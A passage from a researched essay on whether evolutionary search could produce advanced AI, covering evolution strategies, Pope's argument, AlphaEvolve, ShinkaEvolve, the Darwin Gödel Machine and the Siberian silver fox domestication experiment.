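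Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from random weights, which makes their experiment the most informative of the recent ones. The model had six layers of 256 units and used only whole numbers, which ordinary gradient training can't handle well. Trained with 1,048,576 variants per step, it scored 3.40 bits per byte on new text, where lower is better. A network of the same depth and width, but a different design, scored 3.58 with a basic form of gradient training.

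The evolved model used about 180 times as many hours of computing. Neither result was good, since gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, compresses a standard sample of Wikipedia to about 2.9 bits per byte. Evolution did much worse with two variants per step instead of a million.

The experiments suggest that the starting point affects the number of variants much more than the size of the network does:

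| Experiment | Starting point | Parameters | Variants per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salimans and colleagues | Random weights | Up to a few million | 1,440 or 10,000 (later accounts differ) |
| Such and colleagues | Random weights | About 4 million | 1,000 |
| Sarkar and colleagues, small language model | Random weights | Six layers of 256 units | Up to 1,048,576 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Pretrained by gradients | 0.5 to 8 billion | 30 |
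| Sarkar and colleagues, mathematics problems | Pretrained by gradients | 7 billion | Up to 8,192 |

Later work has mostly improved the method for pretrained models. Sarkar and colleagues had earlier raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a difficult mathematics competition from 13% to 30%. Kaya and Hashemi halved the squared error for the same number of tests by testing each direction once and comparing the result with the average of the others. In equal running time, this increased an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66% to 80%. The random changes had to stay tiny, since making them four times larger cut the average reward by 70–100% in two smaller models. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) extends EGGROLL to networks whose units send discrete spikes, where it is useful that evolution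 doesn't need smooth scores.

### Whether the mutations add new abilities

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, used only one round of selection. They generated up to 5,000 variants of a pretrained model by changing it at random, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of problems, and combined those variants' answers to new problems by vote. With the same amount of training computation, this method mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, but it used 50 times as much computation to answer each question.

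A larger share of random changes helped in larger models. Variants that improved at one task often got worse at others. In a small experiment on predicting curves, random changes to a network already trained on several kinds of curve produced good solutions, but random changes to an untrained network were almost useless. Gan and Isola compare searching near an untrained network to looking for a needle in a haystack.

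Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains without changing any weights. They gave each variant a fixed random preference for some pieces of text over others, then selected and voted as before. One model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 63% to 81%, while random changes to the weights raised it to 75% with the same number of trials. For strong models, asking the unchanged model many times and taking the most common answer produced most of the gain.

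Much of this improvement therefore came from getting more reliable answers out of a model that could already produce them. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) similarly suggests that a random change helps when it happens to bring out an ability the model already has. Its search found helpful variants in 12 of 18 models. Dufour and colleagues didn't test evolution strategies that take hundreds of steps and produce a single improved model, so those may add more. But nobody has shown that these strategies can build the abilities that pretraining supplies, and their success on pretrained models is weak evidence about whether evolution could produce intelligence from nothing.

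### Pope's argument about discarded learning

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that natural selection made extremely poor use of the computation that Cotra's anchor counts. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it learned is lost when it dies, and its offspring inherit its genes and have to learn almost everything again. The animal's lifetime affects selection only through the number of offspring it left.

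Pope compared learning in the brain with genetic change, using conservative numbers. A brain that adjusts itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in 20 years, while the genes change once. Most of that learning is lost at death, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Pope used this to explain why human abilities rose so abruptly, and to argue that AI need not make a similar jump, because gradient training keeps the result of every step and so has no comparable loss to recover.

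The argument also undermines the anchor as an estimate of how much computation learning requires. A person born with a brain that learns well becomes an intelligent adult within twenty years. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, those twenty years take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is seventeen orders of magnitude below the anchor.

But evolution had to find that brain, and the discarded lifetimes were its tests. An experimenter comparing two ways of learning also has to let both learn for a while. Pope's argument removes the reason to think an AI project must use 10^41 FLOP, but we can't use it to estimate how much compute a more efficient search for a good learner would take. People may find such a learner by thinking about the problem, as they found backpropagation.

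Some of Pope's readers thought that present AI still lacked the most important kind of learning. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month will learn more mathematics without any new data. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, also kept improving as it practised. One reader argued that language models had no equally open-ended way to improve their own weights.

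Pope answered that a system can improve itself wherever it is better at recognising good work than at producing it. It can generate many attempts, keep the best, and train on them. This works well for games and mathematical proofs, where a computer can check the result. Scientific theories and military strategies have no quick and reliable check, so the scores eventually stop reflecting quality. Self-improvement by gradients therefore needs a test that stays accurate as the candidates get better, much as an evolutionary search for intelligence does.

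Another critic objected that human evolution can't be completely irrelevant, because people would surely have expected something different from AI if intelligence had risen slowly and steadily over millions of years. Pope replied that processes that look alike can have different causes, so an outcome of one needn't predict the other. Pope does accept evidence from brains themselves, reasoning that a much more efficient way of learning must exist because people learn from far less data than language models do.

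### What gradient-trained systems show

The frontier systems of 2026 reach expert level on many written tests. The largest training runs use roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, almost fifteen orders of magnitude less than the evolution anchor. One natural conclusion is that producing intelligence never required anything like evolution's computation. On this reading, engineers achieved this saving, which Shulman and Bostrom couldn't estimate, by designing the learner and training it with gradients.

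The other reading is that the training data already contains the results of the earlier computation. People with evolved brains wrote the text, using language, mathematics and science accumulated over thousands of years. A model that learns to predict a proof benefits from the mathematician's work without repeating the failed attempts. Training also rewards small improvements, because the model is scored on each word it predicts and a slightly better guess earns a slightly better score. Nobody has written such a finely graded series of tests for general intelligence from scratch, but human writing comes close to being one.

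The amount of text that models need supports this second reading. Large models train on roughly ten trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A person who took in one word every second, for sixteen waking hours a day, would meet about 400 million words in twenty years, less than 1/20,000 as many. Evolution probably gave people ways of learning that current systems lack and make up for with far more examples. Children also learn by seeing, touching and acting, so a word count leaves out some of what they learn from, but people born blind also learn to reason well.

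Each reading is right about a different question. Anyone who wants to build advanced AI can use human text regardless of its origin, and the relatively small amount of compute used to train frontier systems is evidence that the evolution anchor is far too high for that purpose. Someone trying to evolve intelligence in a simulated world would have no such text, and the success of language models gives little reason to expect that search to need little compute. AlphaZero comes closest to a counterexample, since it reached superhuman play without studying any human games, but those games have simple rules and a clear winner, and general intelligence has no comparable test.

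Text could help an evolutionary search too, as the small model trained by Sarkar and colleagues shows. If the compute penalty for using evolution instead of gradients stayed at a factor of 180, an entire frontier training run would take about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, or a year of work by a one-gigawatt data centre. In the worst case for a model with a trillion parameters, it would take about 10^38 FLOP. With today's chips, that would use as much energy as the world consumes in roughly 100,000 years. Nobody has measured how the penalty grows as models get larger, so the true figure could lie anywhere in this range. Even at the low end, gradient training would do the same job with a small fraction of the compute.

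### AI-generating algorithms

Evolutionary search can also be combined with gradient training, as in the experiments on image classifiers. In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, who also worked on the genetic algorithm for Atari, proposed a research programme based on this combination. Its goal is an AI-generating algorithm, in which an outer search looks for a system that learns well and an inner process does the learning. The outer search may be evolutionary, and the inner process would usually use gradients. Clune contrasted this with the approach of most AI researchers, who, he wrote, try to discover the components of intelligence one at a time and expect somebody to assemble them later.

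The outer search must find the network's design, the rule by which it learns, and the environments in which it learns. AutoML-Zero searched for a learning rule, and Real and colleagues had searched for designs. Clune considered the environments the least studied part. He and colleagues made an early attempt with POET (2019), which invented obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while evolution strategies trained the walkers from random weights. When a walker did well on another course, the system could move it there. Some walkers eventually crossed courses that the same training method couldn't solve when it trained walkers on them from the start.

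Clune argued mainly from the history of image recognition, where learned features replaced the ones researchers had designed by hand. He expected the same to happen to designs and learning rules. He thought that either designing these by hand or learning them might produce general AI first, and asked for more investment in the second approach, which most researchers were neglecting.

This proposal avoids the waste that Pope describes only if the outer search needs few trials. If each candidate had to learn for as long as a child does, using 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a one-gigawatt data centre could test about 70,000 candidates a year, or 70 generations of 1,000. If each candidate needed a full frontier training run, the data centre could test about 200 a year. Pope objects that AI developers have found a better way to use a large budget, by trying out designs on small models and then training a single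 big one.

An outer search can use the same shortcut by judging its candidates on smaller networks and shorter training runs. It then selects for learners that improve quickly while small, so it may discard some that start slowly but would keep improving at a much larger scale.

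## Selecting among strategies that already work

When each trial takes a lot of time or computation, a search is impractical if most of its candidates don't function. It can avoid this by choosing among strategies that already work. A strategy here is a complete way of acting that a computer can score by its results, such as a policy for playing a game, a program that solves a problem, or the instructions and tools an AI agent uses.

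A random change to the text of a program usually stops it from running, and most crashes look alike. If one variant in a million runs, testing whether a variant runs provides about 0.00002 bits of information on average. A test that half of all variants pass provides one bit per trial, nearly 50,000 times as much.

Someone must first supply a working strategy and a way of changing it that usually leaves it working. In some experiments, the initial strategy and the way of changing it already contain most of the result.

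### Evolving a player of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting always scores more in a single round, but over many rounds the players can reward and punish each other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments for the repeated game. A simple entry called Tit for Tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

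Axelrod (1987) used a genetic algorithm to search for good strategies from a random start in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. One round has four possible outcomes, so three rounds have 64 possible histories. A string of 64 letters, each C (cooperate) or D (defect), determines what a player does after each history, and six more letters supply an imaginary history for the opening moves. There are 2^70, or about 10^21, possible 70-letter strings, and every one is a legal strategy.

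Each run started with 20 random strings. Every string played 151 rounds against each of eight opponents from the second tournament, and the more successful ones had more offspring. After 50 generations, or about 1,000 strategies, the typical member of the population did as well as Tit for Tat.

In 11 of the 40 runs it did substantially better, by doing something that none of the tournament entries had managed. These strategies defected in the first round and sometimes the second, and used the response to work out what kind of opponent they faced. They then exploited the one opponent that was exploitable and established cooperation with most of the others. Recombination helped, since only 5 of 40 runs did this well when each offspring had a single parent.

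A thousand trials is very few for a space of 10^21 strategies, but Axelrod had designed the space so that every strategy could already remember three rounds and respond to them. None could evolve to remember four. The eight opponents also never changed, and Axelrod thought the best strategies would probably do badly against others. Most of the remaining runs settled on something like Tit for Tat and stayed there. At that point, a mutation that makes a strategy defect first lowers its score unless the strategy can already use what it learns by defecting.

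Axelrod also ran ten populations whose members played each other instead of the fixed opponents. Cooperation collapsed at first, because few players returned it. After ten or twenty generations, strategies that cooperated with cooperators without letting defectors exploit them began to spread, and scores recovered. Nobody has to write harder and harder tests here, because the opponents improve along with the players.

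### Populations of agents that learn

In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used the same idea on a much larger scale. They trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game in a three-dimensional maze, using only the screen image and the score. Each agent learned by gradient training. From time to time, the computer replaced a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one and made small random changes to the copy's settings, such as how fast it learned and how much it valued picking up a flag. The copy kept the stronger agent's trained weights, so it could play well immediately.

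The agents learned through gradient-based training, and selection tuned how they learned. Each agent played about 450,000 five-minute games, which is a little over four years of continuous play, or nearly 130 years for the whole population. The agents eventually beat strong human players.

That same year, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar began by imitating nearly a million human games, which alone placed it above about 84% of ranked players. A league of 12 agents then trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's AI chips. The league kept almost 900 frozen copies of past agents as opponents, so that new agents wouldn't lose the ability to beat old strategies. Some agents trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players on the official server.

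AlphaStar is a weak example of evolution, even though six weeks is a human timescale. The league mostly selected opponents, while gradient training made nearly all the changes to the agents, and the starting policy was trained on human games. In both games, agents were also tested by competition, which rewards only what helps them win. Nobody has found a game in which steady improvement would require general intelligence.

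### Language models as the source of changes

Programs can express far more than a string of 70 letters, but random changes usually break them. Since 2022, several groups have therefore had a language model propose the changes. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's version, which works like this:

1. A database stores every program tried so far with its score. The user supplies the first program, which can be very crude but has to run.
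2. The computer picks one program to improve and several others as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt along with their scores and a description of the problem.
3. A language model replies with an edit, giving the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
4. The computer applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it with a function that the user wrote. Easy tests can come first, so that poor programs fail before they use much computing time.
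5. The new program goes into the database, where a good score makes it more likely to serve as a parent.

In one illustration, the model is asked to improve an image classifier that is right 86.2% of the time. It adds three blocks of layers to the existing three, on the grounds that three are too few, and switches to a training method that discourages large weights. Random character changes would almost never produce three valid new lines that fit the rest of the program. *EvoMaestro* (2026) likewise contrasts the random perturbations of classical evolutionary search with edits based on reading the program.

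Joel Lehman and colleagues compared random mutation with edits by a language model in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They trained the model on changes programmers made to code, then tested whether it could repair a short program in a single edit. Random mutation succeeded exponentially less often as they added bugs, and never repaired a program with five. The language model did almost as well with four bugs as with one, but noticeably worse with five. They then used the model to evolve programs that design walking robots in a two-dimensional simulation. Starting from a few handwritten examples, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs.

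FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, evolved functions of up to 10 or 20 lines. Its best-known result is on the cap set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, beating the previous record of 496. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch used millions of samples from small language models, and larger models didn't help.

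AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, works on programs hundreds of lines long, and benefits from better language models. Its most famous result is a way of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method published in 1969. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

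A search that needs fewer candidates can use more computation to judge each one, so AlphaEvolve's thousandfold drop in samples doesn't mean that it uses a thousandth of the computation. FunSearch could use up to 20 minutes of one processor's time on a test, so a million tests could take up to 330,000 hours. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate, so 3,000 tests could take 300,000 hours. These are upper limits, and many tests in mathematics take seconds.

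*ShinkaEvolve* (2025), from Sakana AI, is designed to reduce the number of candidates further. One of its problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached a sum of 2.63598 in 150 generations, for about $12 in language model fees, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Neither paper's headline result shows whether evolution was responsible, because a good language model might have found the same programs without it.

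### What selection adds

Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with a version that always started again from the first program. The full system did better on both problems they tested.

An outside comparison was less favourable to evolution. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two very simple methods, giving each the same instructions, the same family of language models and $20 for each of nine mathematical problems. The first simple method asked a model for many separate programs and kept the best. The second showed the model a random handful of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of their scores, and asked for more. Both simple methods selected for high scores only at the end.

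| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate programs | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Programs based on random earlier ones | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The second method did slightly better than ShinkaEvolve overall and took one to three hours per problem instead of about ten. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each problem, so the exact count doesn't mean much. Risi works at Sakana AI, and Gideoni did part of the work there, but if anything those ties would give them a reason to favour ShinkaEvolve.

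The starting information made a large difference. ShinkaEvolve's usual instructions for the circle problem include expert hints, such as where to place the large circles. It found its published answer in all three runs with these instructions, but in only one of three with minimal instructions. For another problem, Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the mathematical formulation so that the search covered a larger class of functions. All three methods then improved the result from 0.3521 to 0.3482, where lower is better. Searching within the old formulation had improved it by only 0.0002, about a twentieth as much.

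*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, also found that a good formulation or a hint about a theorem could determine whether the search produced a new result or got stuck. People supplied those formulations. This is probably the most important finding in this group of studies, because a search that can't change its formulation can't exceed that formulation's limits.

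Selection can even do harm when the scores are noisy. Gideoni and colleagues also searched for "scaffolds", programs that combine several calls to a language model, and judged them on competition mathematics. When they measured each scaffold only three times, the search tended to keep scaffolds that had scored well by luck. On new problems, every automatically chosen scaffold did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. When they measured each scaffold ten times, ShinkaEvolve did not clearly differ from separate random programs.

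Selection may still be useful. On one problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593, while ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and the two simple methods each reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so we can't tell how much selection contributed to its result. Fairer tests should be possible because Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

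Other systems report gains over ShinkaEvolve in their own comparisons. *CodeEvolve* (2025) did better on six of nine problems with matched budgets. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes high fees and large differences between runs as the main obstacles. Its method asks the model for several different candidates in one call, and for more when progress stalls. If results differ a lot between runs, though, CodeEvolve's lead on six of nine problems could easily be luck.

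Language models may also propose too narrow a range of changes. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) had models repeatedly rewrite programs, with no selection, to test whether they kept producing new structures or drifted towards a few recurring ones. ShinkaEvolve guards against this by comparing each new program with those already stored. If one is too similar, another language model judges whether it is meaningfully different. Random mutation is wasteful, but it is not biased towards the kinds of program people have written before, and a search for something unfamiliar may need that lack of bias.

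### Agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to evolving an AI than the experiments described so far, because it evolves the agent that makes the changes rather than solutions to a problem. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent, a language model that could run commands and edit files. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Since such proofs are infeasible in practice, Zhang and colleagues tested each change on programming tasks.

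In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. A second language model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests one general improvement. The agent then edits its own code to make that improvement. Any new version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

One run tried 80 new agents, took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Even though the changes were informed, only 51.3% of the new agents could still edit code. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks used from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, a second test, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise file-editing tools and choosing the best of several attempts at a task.

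Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always continues from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always continues from the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The scores here come from samples of tasks, so the Polyglot score is higher than on the full set. Keeping an archive clearly helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. Novelty search similarly found the way out of a misleading maze by keeping robots that were no closer to the exit.

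The evidence that the agents became better at improving themselves is weaker. The 11-point gap between the full method and the version with a fixed modifier is only about twice what chance would typically produce between two equally good agents on 200 tasks. The full run also cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version with a fixed modifier. However, three runs of the full method on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7%.

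SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. The absolute score of 50% is therefore weak evidence of the agent's ability. The rise from 20% is more informative, because the first and last agents used the same language model and so had the same exposure to the benchmark in training. The model that suggested improvements had access to the hidden tests, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign that agents had copied answers.

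The best evidence that the improvement was real is that it carried over to other tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score, though it had not evolved on that benchmark. It also raised a newer language model's score on SWE-bench from 19% to 59.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues put two other models into the agent that evolved on Polyglot, each model's score rose by only about one percentage point. Some of the improvements evidently made up for weaknesses of one model.

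Later systems change more of the process. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure it uses to make modifications.

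### Does this count as evolving advanced AI quickly?

The number of candidates per search has fallen a long way in a few years:

| System | Candidates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FunSearch (2023) | Millions | Up to 20 minutes on one processor for each |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Thousands | Up to about 100 hours of computing for each |
| ShinkaEvolve (2025), circle problem | About 150 | About $12 in total |
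| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | 80 | About $22,000 in total |

The tasks differ, so these figures don't measure a rate of progress. Still, a search that needs 80 candidates is far smaller than one that needs 10^41 FLOP, and someone could reasonably conclude that directed evolution is now fast enough to produce advanced AI within years.

The main problem with this conclusion is that language models proposed the changes. Gradient training on human writing produced those models and took far more computation than the searches. The models could already program, and had usually learned what experts had tried on similar problems. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with better models, which suggests that much of its speed comes from them. These results are good evidence that informed variation can save an enormous number of trials, but they give almost no support to the idea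 that evolution could have produced the models quickly.

All these systems also need an automatic score. Novikov and colleagues say this puts tasks that require manual experiments outside AlphaEvolve's scope. Even in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, writing a good score is difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. The search itself may take a day, but getting from a vague goal to a useful result also takes those months of preparation.

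These searches also evolved things much smaller than an AI. AlphaEvolve improved components such as scheduling rules and mathematical routines. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the software around a language model but never changed the model itself. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the model for future work because of the computation required, and they acknowledge that its quality limits what the agents can do. After 80 rounds, the best agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent and worse than the leading commercial ones.

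### Improvements that help to train the next model

Defenders of the claim can reply that improvements to components accumulate. If evolutionary search makes training faster, the next language model will be better and will propose better changes. Part of this loop already exists. Gemini language models propose AlphaEvolve's edits, and Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that it sped up an important matrix calculation in Gemini by 23%, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

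A 1% reduction is useful to a company that spends so much on computing, but it makes little difference to the date of advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, training computation grows by a factor of 3.6 a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow by 1% about every three days. Doubling the speed of training would take about 70 separate improvements of this size.

The two percentages also imply that the matrix calculation took up about 5% of Gemini's training time, so no speedup to it could have saved more than that. Large gains would therefore have to come from improving many components or from changing the learning method. Scoring a change to the learning method takes much more compute, because each test requires training a model.

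A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described wider use but gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing a computer's fast temporary memory, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google chose these examples to promote a product, and Klarna's code may have had far more room for improvement than Gemini's.

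The researchers' time that AlphaEvolve saves may matter more than the computing time it saves. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that the time needed to optimise a calculation of this kind had fallen from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. If researchers can try ideas several times as fast, progress could speed up by much more than 1%. It would not speed up by the same factor, because researchers still have to choose the problems, write the scoring functions and wait for large training runs to finish.

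Showing that the loop is accelerating would require measuring whether each new model finds larger improvements than the last, after accounting for the easiest improvements being found first. The published figures cover one generation of the loop, with a gain of about 1%.

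## The fox domestication experiment and the dispute over it

Optimists base their idea of how fast evolutionary search could work on animal breeding, and the usual example is an experiment on silver foxes that began in Siberia in 1959. The silver fox is a dark-coated variety of the red fox, farmed for its fur. Dmitry Belyaev, the Soviet geneticist who started the experiment, wanted to understand how wolves had become dogs.

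Many domesticated mammals have features that their wild relatives lack, such as floppy ears, curly tails, white patches and longer breeding seasons. Biologists call these traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that they had a single cause, selection for tameness, because whatever people wanted an animal for, they had to start with individuals that tolerated them. He thought that breeding for tameness would alter the genes that control hormones and development, and so change the rest of the body as a side effect. He tested this by breeding foxes for tameness alone to see whether the other traits appeared.

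Genetics was a dangerous subject in the Soviet Union at the time, and Belyaev had lost a post in Moscow in 1948 for defending it. He set up the experiment in Novosibirsk with Lyudmila Trut, who ran the daily work and continued the experiment after he died in 1985.

### Choosing the parents

Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, describes how the team tested their descendants. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The experimenter did this once in a cage and once in an enclosure, where the pup could approach either the person or another pup. The team repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven months old. Soon afterwards, when the foxes were old enough to breed, the team sorted them into classes:

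| Class | Behaviour towards the experimenter |
|---|---|
| III | Runs away, or bites when someone handles it |
| II | Allows petting but shows no friendliness |
| I | Is friendly, wags its tail and whines |
| IE ("elite") | Seeks people out, whimpers for attention, sniffs and licks them |

The team added the elite class in the sixth generation, when some foxes had become friendlier than the original scale allowed for. Selection was strict, and in the years before 1999 no more than 4 or 5% of males and about 20% of females became parents.

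A fox can also become tame because people feed and handle it. To keep such learning from affecting the results, the researchers did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief, timed contact with people. Pups stayed with their mothers for six to eight weeks, then with their litter mates, and moved to separate cages at three months.

For comparison, the institute kept farm foxes that it did not select for behaviour and bred another line for aggression towards people. The team also mated some tame foxes with foxes from commercial farms, which limited inbreeding and added genetic variation for selection to act on.

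### How tame the foxes became

The share of elite pups rose from 18% by the tenth generation to 35% by the twentieth and 70–80% in 1999, after 30 to 35 generations. Foxes breed once a year, so the first elite foxes appeared within about six years, but it took most of four decades and 45,000 foxes for them to become a large majority. The experiment continued and had reached 58 generations by early 2017, according to Trut's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*.

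Ordinary farm fox pups begin to fear unfamiliar things at six weeks old, but pups from the tame line started at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, was slightly more than half that of the comparison foxes. After about 30 generations, it had halved again.

There is good evidence that much of the tameness is inherited. In the early 1960s, Trut's team crossed foxes that behaved differently, gave newborn pups to other mothers and transplanted embryos between mothers. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively farm foxes reacted to people. Russian Life (2019) likewise reports that when researchers exchanged embryos between aggressive and docile foxes, upbringing made little difference.

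Researchers outside Siberia have also tested descendants of the tame line. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025), a review of fur farming, describes a comparison with ordinary Finnish farm foxes by Harri and colleagues. The tame line's descendants were more willing to take food from a person's hand. They also had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood before and after being caught and restrained. Hybrids of the two groups fell in between, as expected if the difference is genetic. No group had more than 19 animals, but hormone levels are harder to misjudge than friendliness.

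### Genes, brains and following a person's gaze

*The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) summarises two studies from that year that looked for the genes involved. Anna Kukekova and colleagues found a region of chromosome 15 that appears to have changed during domestication. It contains SorCS, a gene that affects how connections between nerve cells change, and so may affect memory and learning. Wang and colleagues found more than a hundred genes whose activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, differed between the tame and aggressive lines. Some of these genes affect how the brain responds to serotonin, a chemical involved in restraining aggression. But both lines had changed under selection, so a difference between them doesn't show which one moved away from ordinary farm foxes.

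In 2021, Erin Hecht and colleagues compared the brains of 30 male foxes, some bred for tameness, some bred for aggression, and some ordinary farm foxes. Both the tame and the aggressive foxes had more grey matter than the ordinary ones, in many of the same regions. The extra grey matter alone can't explain tameness, since the aggressive foxes had it too.

Dugatkin also reports a 2005 result that the tame foxes could follow a person's gaze as well as dogs can. This is the nearest thing to a gain in intelligence, and it was a side effect, since nobody had selected the foxes for it. It may not require a better brain, though, because a fox that isn't afraid of people has more opportunity to pay attention to what they are doing.

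### Patches, ears and tails

Between the eighth and tenth generations, some foxes began to lose pigment in parts of their coats, and a few had a white star on the face. Floppy ears and rolled tails came next. After 15 to 20 generations, some foxes had shorter legs and tails, or misaligned jaws.

Reproduction changed as well. Tame foxes matured about a month earlier, and Trut reports that they had one more pup per litter on average. Some females mated outside the normal season, which fur farmers had tried for decades to achieve. None of the pups from these matings survived to adulthood.

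Trut thinks many of these traits come from changes in the timing of development. Newborn fox pups have floppy ears, for example, so an adult with floppy ears may have kept them. White patches have a similar explanation. In foxes with a gene called Star, the cells that will produce pigment reach parts of the skin about two days late and may die as a result.

Belyaev had no detailed mechanism connecting such changes to tameness. In 2014, Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch proposed one based on the neural crest, cells in the early embryo that migrate to many parts of the body and help form the skull, cartilage, pigment cells and hormone-producing glands. If breeding for tameness reduces the number of these cells that migrate, a single change could make an animal calmer, whiten parts of its coat and soften its ears.

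The theory is appealing, but most of the traits it was meant to explain are rare in the foxes. Trut herself gave their frequency as between a few in a hundred and a few in ten thousand. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, collected the figures for both populations:

| Trait | Foxes selected for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
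|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Floppy ears feature in nearly every popular account of the experiment, but the tame line had only about six more foxes per 10,000 whose ears were slow to stand up. The difference was much larger for white patches and curled tails, so these traits are better evidence for Belyaev's theory.

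### The foxes of Prince Edward Island

Belyaev accurately described the experiment's founding animals as farm foxes, and Trut wrote in 1999 that they were already tamer than wild foxes. Many accounts still say that he began with wild animals. Undark's *The Fox in the Time Machine*, for example, describes how foxes that fled from people or attacked when cornered turned into foxes that begged for belly rubs within six years. Belyaev added to the confusion by also calling his unselected foxes "wild controls".

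In 2015 the biologist Raymond Coppinger visited a fox museum on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada. *Why Are These Foxes Tame?*, a news article about the dispute, reports that what he saw there surprised him. He later traced the history of the Siberian foxes with Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and Elinor Karlsson.

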